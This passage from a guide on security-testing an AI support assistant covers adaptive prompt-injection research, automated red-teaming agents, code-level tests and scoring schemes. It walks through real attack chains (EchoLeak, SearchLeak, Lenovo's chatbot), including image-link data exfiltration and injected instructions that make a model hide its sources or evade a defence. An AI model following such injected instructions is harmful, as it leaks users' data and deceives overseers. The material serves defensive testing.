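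All these calculations assume independent trials, but trials that reuse the same ticket often aren't independent. Suppose the testers wrote 20 different tickets and submitted each one five times. If the four successes came from four tickets, each of those worked once in five tries. If all four came from one ticket, it worked four times in five, and an attacker who discovered it would send only that ticket. The overall success rate would be 4% either way. In the second case, the interval is also too narrow, because the testers tried 20 different attacks, not 100. The report should give the number of successes for each ticket as well as the total.

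More fundamentally, the interval of 1.6% to 9.8% applies only to further trials drawn from the same collection of tickets, against the same version of the product. It gives no information about new tickets that a real attacker might devise.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier tests, usually with a fixed set of known attacks, had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, instead let the attacker learn from each failure, and got success rates above 90% against most of them.

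They used four kinds of attack:

- In gradient attacks, software calculates which changes to a prompt would push the model towards the forbidden output. The team used this on only one defence and considers it unreliable for language models.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and has its own parameters adjusted to produce higher-scoring ones.
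- In a search attack, one language model writes variations of an injection, a second scores the results from 1 to 10, and software keeps the promising variations as material for the next round.
- In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people wrote attacks by hand.

The team ran the search attack on 80 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, using up to 800 queries for each scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack worked, first AgentDojo's fixed attack and then the search.

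| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

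The row for GPT-5 Mini with no extra defence is the most instructive. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score, but the search broke three quarters of the scenarios, typically after about 58 queries.

Tests of MELON show how an attacker can adapt to a particular defence. MELON first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the model again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the same data. If a tool call appears in both runs, it must have come from the data rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. On one model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of the defence. When the team gave the attacking model that description, it soon wrote injections that instructed the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

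As a group, people did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them attacked independently while the search had one run per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

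These percentages aren't comparable with the assistant's 4%. The search counts a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries works, and by that measure an assistant with a steady 4% failure rate per query would fail almost every time. The extra tries alone may also explain some of the gap between the fixed attack and the search, but real attackers get extra tries too, so this does little to excuse the defences' failures.

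The automated attackers also produced false results. In tests of a defence called StruQ, the attacking model had to make the target model print a certain phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This scored highly but revealed little about the defence. The team therefore checked all its reported attacks by hand.

The search experiment also left out CaMeL and other designs that fix the plan in advance, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against using prompts, training and filters as a main defence, but not against the architectural restrictions.

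### Results from 2026

Later work mostly supports Nasr and colleagues, although the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had held fixed attacks to low success rates, including PIGuard and MELON. In *PIArena* (2026), attacks that changed strategy in response to the defence were more effective than fixed templates against nearly all defences. Defences that worked on one benchmark also often failed on others.

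*AutoDojo* (2026) found a smaller effect against DRIFT, one of the stronger defences it tested. Attack success rose from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both rates more than doubled, but a vendor might still accept 1.5% for a low-risk feature.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed every secret within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. Only one of nine defence configurations prevented every leak, and it was tested with 15,000 attacks. It was a check in the application's own code that examined each reply before the user received it. Such a check works well when the vendor knows what the secret looks like, but it would be harder to write one that detects a false promise to a customer.

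Dziemian and colleagues' competition offers the largest sample of human attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. They had advantages over a real attacker, since they could read the conversation before the injection and knew which tool call to aim for. But the competition tested only single-turn attacks.

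Fixed attacks and attacks copied from that competition are much less effective against newer models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that less than 1% of the attacks transferred from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. This is the best evidence for the view that developers are solving the problem through training, and the team set out to test that view.

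The team built a stronger attacker, a swarm of AI agents divided into groups that each start with a different strategy. The agents try injections, see how the target responds, post notes on a shared whiteboard, and look up other groups' best attempts. When an attack succeeds, the software can save it for future runs. The team used the swarm on 100 scenarios with harmless goals like the one in the vital-signs example.

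The swarm still found working injections, even against models that had seemed robust in the public competition. Every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. Openly available models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted injections poorly despite doing well on tests of general ability.

The experiment made attacks easier than they would be in ordinary use. The team switched off Google's protections around Gemini and used harmless goals, which may be easier to achieve than harmful ones. The swarm also saw each target's response in detail, while someone attacking the support assistant would usually see only its reply. Still, a vendor can't treat a low attack success rate as permanent, because it depends on the attacker's model and attackers will have better models next year.

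In a two-week assessment of the assistant, it makes sense to run the fixed set of attacks first, since this takes little effort and finds the obvious failures. The testers can then spend most of their time adapting the attacks that nearly worked. They should report the two sets of results separately, with the number of tries for each.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

AI agents can now run most of a red-teaming campaign themselves. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent from their security company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. An operator describes the goals in ordinary English. The agent then chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the answers and writes up the findings.

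In Dreadnode's case study, one operator tested Meta's Llama Scout without writing any code. The agent pursued 68 goals, such as producing ransomware or a biased job advertisement, using three attack methods and five settings for transforming prompts. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. Dreadnode reports an attack success rate of 85%.

The paper's own breakdown supports a lower figure than 85%. It classes 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by 674, but the full and partial jailbreaks add up to only 421, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. Each attack had an average of about 11 trials in which to succeed.

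Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current leading models. The agent attacked the model outside any product, and the goals concerned harmful text and bias. The case study included nothing like an instruction hidden in a ticket or an unauthorised refund, although Dreadnode says its tool can also test agents.

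The same Kimi model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that more cautious models sometimes refuse to write attacks because they take the operator for a criminal. A team that relies on such an agent should check which categories it refused to test, because otherwise the team could mistake the agent's refusal for a strength of the target.

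Dheekonda and colleagues haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and they acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. Dheekonda also says that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. The saving in labour is still believable, and an operator who doesn't have to assemble scripts can repeat the campaign after every change to the product.

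In the case study, the software rated 232 findings critical, and someone then has to decide which are real and which are scoring errors. Dreadnode's tool lets a person reclassify each finding and then recalculates the totals, a feature that CSET didn't find in the tools it surveyed.

### What the trials find and miss

Besides measuring a compliance rate, trials can show that the model gives in to a polite customer over ten messages. They also uncover phrasings that few people would think to try, such as the misspelled warning in the Comet audit. One injection that Nasr and colleagues found got past a commercial filter because it was written as a routine company policy. The fake policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. It contained no suspicious words, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block many real office memos.

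Measuring that trade-off requires running the product. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defence and 39% with PIGuard in place, a drop that a vendor looking only at attack rates would have missed.

Model-level testing misses flaws that no prompt can expose, such as a password in a public code repository, and it is poor at finding flaws that appear only in rare conditions. The assistant might behave differently when the payment service times out halfway through a refund, or when a very long ticket pushes the system prompt out of the model's context window. OWASP recommends provoking such conditions, but testers first have to know about them, usually from reading the code.

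Testers also can't identify the cause of a successful attack from the transcript alone. If the assistant pays an excessive refund, the transcript shows only that the model acted on a false claim. The tester might recommend a firmer system prompt, run the same ticket again and find that the attack fails. But the refund software would still have no limit, so a different ticket could still obtain an excessive refund.

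### Whether a low rate is good enough

The vendor may reply that 4% is acceptable. Human support staff also fall for false stories, probably more often than that, and companies still employ them. No filter for spam or card fraud is perfect either, and a business that waited for a rate of zero would never release an assistant.

This is a fair argument where each success does limited harm and attackers can't make many attempts. Suppose the refund software capped each refund at $50. If attackers sent 1,000 tickets and 4% worked, the vendor would lose about $2,000, which it could weigh against the money the assistant saves. Alerts also help. OWASP allows a tester to pass a system despite a successful attack if the vendor would detect the attack and respond in time to keep the harm acceptable.

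The comparison with staff doesn't hold when an attacker can easily make repeated attempts. A person who receives the same odd request forty times will mention it to a colleague, but the assistant handles each ticket separately. The attacker can also use the thirty-nine failed versions to improve the fortieth. Unless the vendor limits or monitors attempts, the 98% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more relevant than the 4% chance of success in a single attempt.

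The size of the harm matters even more. OWASP cautions against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers seldom observe it. Without a refund limit, one successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves in a year, and no achievable success rate would be low enough to justify that risk. A refund limit can't prevent false answers in the chat window, so the vendor has to decide what rate of them it will tolerate and keep measuring it.

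## Testing where model output meets code

An attack on the support assistant does harm only if hostile text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the surrounding software carries out the model's output. Testing the whole product covers all three steps at once, while four joint tests examine them separately. OWASP recommends some version of each of the four tests. Three of the tests can run without the model, so they are quick and give the same result every time.

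### Sending tool calls without the model

The tester writes tool calls by hand and sends them directly to the refund software, or to the gateway that checks calls before the software receives them. These calls should take the same route as the model's and carry the credentials that the live software would attach. A tester using an administrator's credentials might obtain a refund that no customer's ticket could trigger.

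Suppose the tester has set up a made-up customer with one $40 order:

| Tool call | Expected result | Meaning of any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 on the customer's order | Paid | The test copy is broken, so its refusals prove nothing |
| Refund another $30 on the same order | Refused | The software doesn't add up earlier refunds |
| Refund $400 on the same order | Refused | The code has no limit on the amount |
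| Refund $30 on another customer's order | Refused | The software accepts any order number it receives |
| Refund $30 with no customer logged in | Refused | Anyone who can reach the software can order refunds |

The assistant's refund software pays the $400, which confirms defect 2 without any prompts. It also pays the second $30, so a limit on each call wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could stay under the limit and repeat the call.

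A refusal shows only how the software handles the case the tester tried. Software that refuses to pay $400 might still pay 400 in another currency, so the tester should read the check in the code and choose calls near its edges. In some calls, the tester should also replace the order number with a fragment of a database command, since OWASP points out that a server offering tools to a model may be open to SQL injection like any other server.

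### Searching as two users

To test retrieval, the tester runs the same search under two accounts with different rights and reads the passages before the software adds them to the prompt. In OWASP's example, only members of Group A may read a document. The tester first searches as a member and must get at least one passage from the document. The tester then runs the same search as someone outside the group, and the test fails if any passage from the document comes back. Without the first search, the test could pass merely because the query was poor or the document never entered the index.

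For the support assistant, the two accounts belong to customers of different tenants. The tester adds a document to one tenant's manuals, searches for it as that tenant's customer, and within 15 minutes repeats the search as the other tenant's customer. The second search returns the first tenant's passages from the cache, which is defect 1.

The tester could easily miss this defect by querying the assistant's index, which OWASP suggests as an alternative to querying the retriever. That test would pass because the fault is in the cache in front of the index. The search therefore has to go through the same function that the live product uses.

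The order of the searches also matters. If the outsider searches first, the cache stores the outsider's passages and then returns them to the tenant's own customer. The tester would find the document missing from the search results of the one account that should receive it, and might blame the query.

OWASP advises also running such tests against a deliberately faulty copy, to confirm that they detect the fault. A copy of the assistant with the original cache key would work. OWASP also recommends testing changes in access rights, for example by removing a user's access to a document and searching again. If an old result is still in the cache, the user may still receive the document.

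Testing access control through prompts produces a much less useful result. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security company NVISO, describes a chatbot built to be vulnerable, with three tools that report the weather, fetch company documents and send email. An administrator may use all three, but a test user may only ask about the weather. The chatbot's code adds a note about the user's role to each message and leaves the model to enforce these limits.

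The consultant used Promptfoo, a tool in which one language model writes attacks and another grades the replies. At first, 93.33% of the test cases passed, but a manual check found a break that the grading model had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. The pass rate was 73.3% with a strategy that refines its attacks over several attempts. These percentages match 14, 13 and 11 passes in 15 cases.

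In one case, the test user claimed to be travelling and unable to open a confidential file, and the model refused to fetch it. In another, the user claimed to be new to the purchasing department and to need the vendors' prices, and the model presented text as the contents of the same file.

The pass rate changed with the grading and the attack strategy, but the code had no authorisation check in any run. A direct test would call the document tool once as the administrator and once as the test user. Both calls would return the document, and the second would prove the check is missing. The consultant identifies the same root cause and built the chatbot to demonstrate the tool, so the percentages were never meant to show whether a check existed. But a buyer who received only the first figure might think access control was 93% effective.

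### Planting a document

Some hostile text reaches the model through retrieval, and the tester needs to know how often. The tester plants a ticket with hidden instructions in the past cases, as in the model-level trials, and asks questions as another customer of the same tenant. For each question, the tester records whether the planted ticket was retrieved and, if so, whether the model followed its instructions.

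If the planted case appears in another tenant's results, the retrieval code has a fault, whatever the model does next. The case can normally appear in results within its own tenant, because the product is meant to search past cases, but the product fails the test if the model then follows the hidden instructions. If the case never appears, the tester should find out whether the software stripped the hidden text or the search ranked the case too low.

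The tester should count the planted cases that the search returns separately from those the model acts on. Suppose the search returns 60 of 200 planted cases and the model acts on 3 of those 60. The model's compliance rate is 3 in 60, or 5%. Dividing by all 200 gives 1.5%, which makes the model look more than three times as resistant as it is. An attacker who learned to write cases that the search always returns could succeed 5% of the time.

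OWASP also suggests forging the details stored with a document, such as its author or date, to see whether the system then trusts it more. For example, a tester could mark a ticket as coming from the vendor's refunds team.

Attackers can use this route against real support software. Willison, in *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a demonstration by the security company Cato against Atlassian, which makes ticketing software. An outsider files a malicious support ticket, and the attack begins when an employee, who has access the outsider lacks, uses an AI feature that reads it.

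### Giving the interface a hostile reply

Defect 4 is in the staff console, which loads images from any address in the model's text. To expose it, the tester temporarily replaces the model with a stand-in that always returns the same reply. The reply contains an image address that points to a server the tester controls and ends with an invented customer name. The tester then opens the case in the console as a staff member and watches the server's log.

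No request should arrive. On the assistant, one arrives at once with the invented name in it, so the same route could carry a real customer's details. The tester still doesn't know how often an attacker could make the real model write such an address. To find out, the tester would need to run trials with hostile tickets and count the replies that contain such an address.

The stand-in should insert its text before any output filter, so the test includes the filter. The tester then tries replies containing clickable links, web page code, and every way of writing an image address that the console supports. Products from both Microsoft and Lenovo would have failed this kind of test.

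Lenovo's failure closely resembles defect 4. The AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces a report by the news site Cybernews about Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Cybernews researchers asked Lena about a laptop and told it to write the answer as web page code that included a nonexistent image. When the image failed to load, the code made the browser send the researchers' server its session cookies, which show a website that the user has already logged in.

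Lenovo's software saved this reply in the conversation history without sanitizing it. The researchers could then ask for a human agent, whose browser ran the code when the agent opened the chat. With the agent's cookie, an attacker could have entered the support system without a password and perhaps read other customers' conversations. Lenovo fixed the flaw after Cybernews reported it. A tester could have found the flaw without writing a prompt, by passing a stand-in reply to the software.

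Other companies have blocked this route in code. Checkmarx, a software security company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini's output filter recognises external image addresses and won't display them. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon fixed a leak in its workplace assistant, Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. The support assistant's vendor couldn't fully adopt that fix because its staff need some links to work.

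A clean result shows only that the display is safe. Microsoft (2025) lists other ways for data to leave, including tools that can write to a public place. Even a tool that reveals nothing directly can leak one bit of information if an attacker can observe whether the model called it. For example, an attacker could hide text instructing the support assistant to pay them a small refund only if a certain customer has complained before. The attacker would learn the answer from their bank statement, and the rendering test would not detect the leak.

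### The refund attack

Defects 2 and 3 together make one attack. A customer hides an instruction in a ticket to refund far more than the order cost, the model issues the tool call, and the refund software pays. Let *r* be the chance that the hostile text reaches the model, *m* the chance that the model then issues the call, and *c* the chance that the code lets the call through. The chance that one ticket succeeds is

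*r* × *m* × *c*

This is the earlier formula *p* × *q* in more detail, with *p* split into *r* and *m*.

Suppose staff handle half of all tickets without the assistant, so *r* is 0.5. In the trials behind defect 3, *m* was about 0.04, and the hand-written tool calls showed that *c* is 1. One ticket then succeeds with probability 0.02. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tickets succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

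The vendor could reduce *m* with a filter, a firmer system prompt or a different model. Cutting it tenfold, to 0.004, would leave the attacker with about an 18% chance over 100 tickets, but sending 1,000 tickets would bring the chance back to about 86%. The vendor would need an *m* of about 0.0002 to keep the chance over 100 tickets to 1%. Testers would have to run about 15,000 trials without a success to claim with 95% confidence that *m* was that low.

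A limit in the refund software makes *c* zero for every refund above it. This blocks those refunds whatever *m* is, and the tester can confirm the fix with a few tool calls. For refunds within the limit, *c* is still 1, so an attacker who sends 100 tickets has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

The figures are rough because the trials didn't measure exactly this attack. The model might be less likely to issue a call that breaks the limit in its system prompt, which would make *m* lower than 0.04 for excessive refunds. The attacker's tickets may also not be independent. Neither possibility affects the case for enforcing the limit in code, which makes the result zero for any value of *m*.

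Microsoft follows similar reasoning in its own products. It counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for example by leaking data or causing an action the user didn't intend. Since Microsoft doesn't expect to block every injection, it tries to design its systems so that a successful one does no harm.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented real attack of this kind. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. The details became public on 11 June, when Fortune published *New Microsoft Copilot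 flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open or click. But Copilot had to retrieve the email while answering a later question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs made this more likely. The researchers wrote one long email that Copilot's search would divide into many passages. They presented each passage as a guide to a different topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions in all of them. This raises *r* in the refund formula. Ravia, who heads Aim Labs, reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but not how often.

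Microsoft had a classifier in front of the model to catch prompt injection, but it missed the email because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The model then followed the instructions. It selected the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server.

Copilot was supposed to remove external links and images from the model's replies. It removed those written in the usual form of Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, somewhat like a footnote, and Copilot missed links and images written that way. An image in this form loaded automatically, without the employee clicking anything.

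The browser would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, because Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the servers the browser may load images from. The list contained many Microsoft domains, and one of them, used by Teams, had a service that fetched any address it received. The browser sent the image request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. Aim Labs had earlier found a SharePoint service that did the same, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation first.

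The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

An assessor could have looked for each link with a different method:

| Link in the chain | What failed | Method that could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Copilot used a stranger's email and private files to answer one question | Architecture review, by pairing outside email with the displayed reply |
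| Input classifier | It let through instructions that seemed meant for a person | Model-level testing with attacks written for that classifier |
| Model | It put private data in an address because an email told it to | Model-level testing, or a planted email |
| Removal of links and images | It covered only one notation | Code review, or a stand-in reply in every notation |
| Allow-list | It included a service that fetched other addresses | Configuration review, or a penetration test of the listed services |
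| Source of the answer | The email could make Copilot hide its influence | Model-level testing that checks for concealment |

A rendering test could have given a false pass here. If a tester had put an ordinary outside image into a stand-in reply, the browser would have blocked it because its server was not on the allow-list. No request would have arrived, and the tester would not have learned that the image had not been removed from the reply. The tester should therefore also record what the page tries to load, and then try each server on the list.

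Most of the links in the table are much easier to recognise once somebody has found them. Aim Labs also found the whole chain without Microsoft's source code, so a hybrid assessment isn't the only way to discover such an attack. The researchers could test the classifier by sending emails and read the content security policy in a browser. Ravia describes the search through the permitted domains as tedious, and someone with access to the code and a list of Microsoft's services that fetch outside addresses could probably have shortened it considerably.

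The catalogue's classification of the flaw also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy last updated in August 2025, lists it as command injection. The current record, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies it as a failure to make a program's output safe for the next component. The newer classification describes the last part of the chain well, but it doesn't cover the retrieval or the fact that the model followed the injected instructions.

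Reddy and Gujral's table of defences suggests that a strict content security policy would have prevented a zero-click leak, but labelling untrusted text in the prompt wouldn't have. They also mark excluding outside email by default as insufficient. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This claim is more convincing, since an email that Copilot never retrieves can't influence the reply. They ran no experiments, so the table is best read as a list of controls to test.

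### SearchLeak

Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Ravia calls it the first practical attack on this kind of application that criminals could have used. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about Ravia's article, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of these attacks combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. The user had to click the link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

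A year after EchoLeak became public, the security company Varonis disclosed another Copilot attack chain in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack begins when an employee clicks a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contains text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot treated that text as instructions. An architecture reviewer could easily have left the search box off the list of places where untrusted text enters, assuming that only the user types there.

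The instructions made Copilot search the employee's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. A control in Copilot turned any web page code in a reply into harmless text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it requested the image before the control took effect. The allow-list again included a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses, this time Bing's image search. Varonis says the attack needed every one of these steps, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

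Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it blocked data leaks through images with deterministic controls and looked for variants of each flaw that researchers reported. SearchLeak got past those controls less than a year later. A deterministic control makes *c* zero only on the routes it covers, and only if it runs before the harm occurs.

Because of this timing, a tester's stand-in for the model has to send its text in small pieces, at about the speed of the real model. If the stand-in had sent Copilot the hostile reply all at once, the control would probably have cleaned the text before the browser displayed it, and the test would have passed.

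## Rating, fixing and retesting the findings

By the end of testing, the support assistant's assessors have four findings: two flaws in the code, an unsafe staff console and an attack success rate of 4 in 100. The vendor needs all four in one report, ranked by priority, with a way to check each repair.

### What to record

Anyone who opens the right file can confirm that the cache key lacks a company identifier. Defect 3 is harder to confirm, because a developer who submits one hostile ticket will probably see the attack fail and may close the finding as a mistake. The probabilistic nature of AI systems makes their flaws harder to classify, report and fix, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). The record of a model finding therefore has to include the attack's success rate and everything that could change it.

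| Part of the record | Defect 1: the cache | Defect 3: hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | One company's customers receive another company's passages | The model requests a refund for an order that the ticket doesn't openly mention |
| Where | `find_passages`, in the line that builds the cache key | The whole product, through the ticket form |
| Version | The saved version of the code that runs in the live product | The model's dated version, its randomness setting, and the live system prompt, tools and filters |
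| How to reproduce it | Search as company A's customer, then as company B's within 15 minutes | Submit the 20 attached tickets five times each, resetting the test copy before every trial |
| Result | The second search returns company A's passages every time | 4 successes in 100 trials, one from each of four tickets (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) |
| How the team judged it | A tester read the passages before they entered the prompt | A script compared each refund request with the hidden instruction |
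| Attacker's effort | Asking a common question | Fixed tickets, with no changes after a failure |

A code flaw may also show up only some of the time. Someone who prompts the assistant at random might see the cache leak in 2.5% of attempts, but the reviewer knows exactly when it happens and can record that condition instead of the rate. A tester who has only a rate should record that the condition hasn't been found.

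### What CVSS captures

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. The assessor chooses from short lists of options to describe whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the network, how complex the attack is, what account it requires, and whether it depends on another person doing something. The assessor then rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in others connected to it. A formula turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10.

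This works well for the cache defect. The bug-bounty company Intigriti considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings too (*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*).

But CVSS has no field for a success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. An assessor might choose "high" for defect 3 because the attacker needs many attempts, but an attack that worked once in 10,000 tries would get the same rating. The score also doesn't show which model the testers used, so it could stay on file long after the vendor has replaced that model.

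### OWASP's scoring system for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026, when Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced it. It was still the current version in mid-2026, according to the security vendor Spektion, which describes AIVSS as early-stage. The formula has two steps:

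*U* = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + *U*) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score and *U* is the amount added for the agent's capabilities. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 if the product has weak or no mitigations, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

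For the refund attack, the assistant scores 1 on four of the ten factors because it pays without human approval, ordinary language drives its tool calls, its behaviour varies with few constraints, and it has a lasting memory of past cases. It scores 0.5 for the power of its tools, its use of context, and the difficulty of tracing its decisions. It scores 0 for changing identities, working with other agents and modifying itself. *F* is therefore 5.5. The testers have a working attack, so *T* is 0.97.

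The refund attack's CVSS score belongs somewhere between 5.3 and 8.7, depending on how serious the assessor considers an unlimited refund. OWASP gives those scores to two example flaws that an attacker can likewise exploit over the network with an ordinary account and no help from anyone else. The flaw that scores 5.3 does slight damage to integrity, and the one that scores 8.7 gives the attacker complete control of the system.

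| CVSS score | Added for the agent | AIVSS, no credit for the prompt's refund limit | AIVSS, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 7.8 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| 8.7 | 0.7 | 9.4 (Critical) | 7.8 (High) |

OWASP counts a mitigation only if an assessor can show that it works, and a limit written in the system prompt doesn't qualify. The refund attack is therefore rated High or Critical, but an assessor who misread that rule could rate it Medium on the same evidence.

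This calculation doesn't include the success rate. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, but a model that followed 40% of hidden instructions would score the same as one that followed 4%. OWASP writes that assessments of agents need to shift from exploitability to probability, but the formula doesn't yet reflect that shift. The standard report format doesn't require a success rate or a number of trials, and the system's version is optional. Assessors who use the format should put these details in the description.

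AIVSS also tends to give an agent's flaws similar ratings. With the assistant's factors and no mitigation, any flaw with a CVSS score of 3.5 or more is rated High or Critical, as are all ten of OWASP's worked examples. This may be a fair warning about agents in general, but it does little to help the vendor choose what to fix first. OWASP advises against averaging scores or using decimals to rank findings within the same band.

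The formula is unsuitable for recording a repair because strong mitigations reduce a score by at most a third, a figure that OWASP calls provisional. If the vendor added a working limit to the refund software, the attack would still score between 5.2 and 6.3, even though no refund above the limit could go through. The assessors should close that finding and separately rate the remaining problem of false claims within the limit.

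### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft rates AI flaws using a classification instead of a calculated score. The classification, announced in 2023, extends Microsoft's existing severity ratings and covers attacks on individual responses, attacks on training, and attempts to infer confidential information from a model (Microsoft, 2023). A triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) now refers readers to the classification.

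Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect. It is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf without any user interaction. If the attack needs a click or other user interaction, it is Important, one level lower. If the attacker can only influence the model's text, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope.

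The refund attack is Critical on this scale when a customer gets a refund on someone else's order, which was the goal of the model-level trials. An inflated refund on the customer's own order is harder to rate, because the customer abuses the vendor's authority rather than another user's. Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws its list doesn't cover, and Critical seems the closest match because the attacker triggers a privileged payment without anyone's help.

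If staff had to approve every refund, Microsoft's rating would fall to Important. In AIVSS, the factor for acting without approval would fall from 1 to 0, but if the CVSS scores stayed the same, the results would only drop from 7.8 to 7.4 and from 9.4 to 9.3, which are in the same bands. An assessor would probably lower the CVSS score as well, because the attack would now depend on another person.

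Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so an assessor can take the 4% into account, but the classification doesn't specify how much weight to give it. A new draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, rates severity and likelihood separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities and how widely it applies, while likelihood depends on how easy it is to find and use. The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to refunds, and the group advises against relying on it yet.

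The separation is still worth copying. The report on the assistant could list the refund attack as "Critical, 4 successes in 100 trials, attacker can retry freely", which is more informative for the vendor than any combined score. The assessors should also note whether the harm is reversible, since this is one of OWASP's criteria for prioritising agent findings.

A lack of known incidents isn't a good reason to lower a finding's likelihood rating. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, despite few recorded cases. OWASP says companies work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones reach the public databases (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). This is plausible, but there would also be few recorded cases if such attacks were rare.

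### Merging findings by root cause

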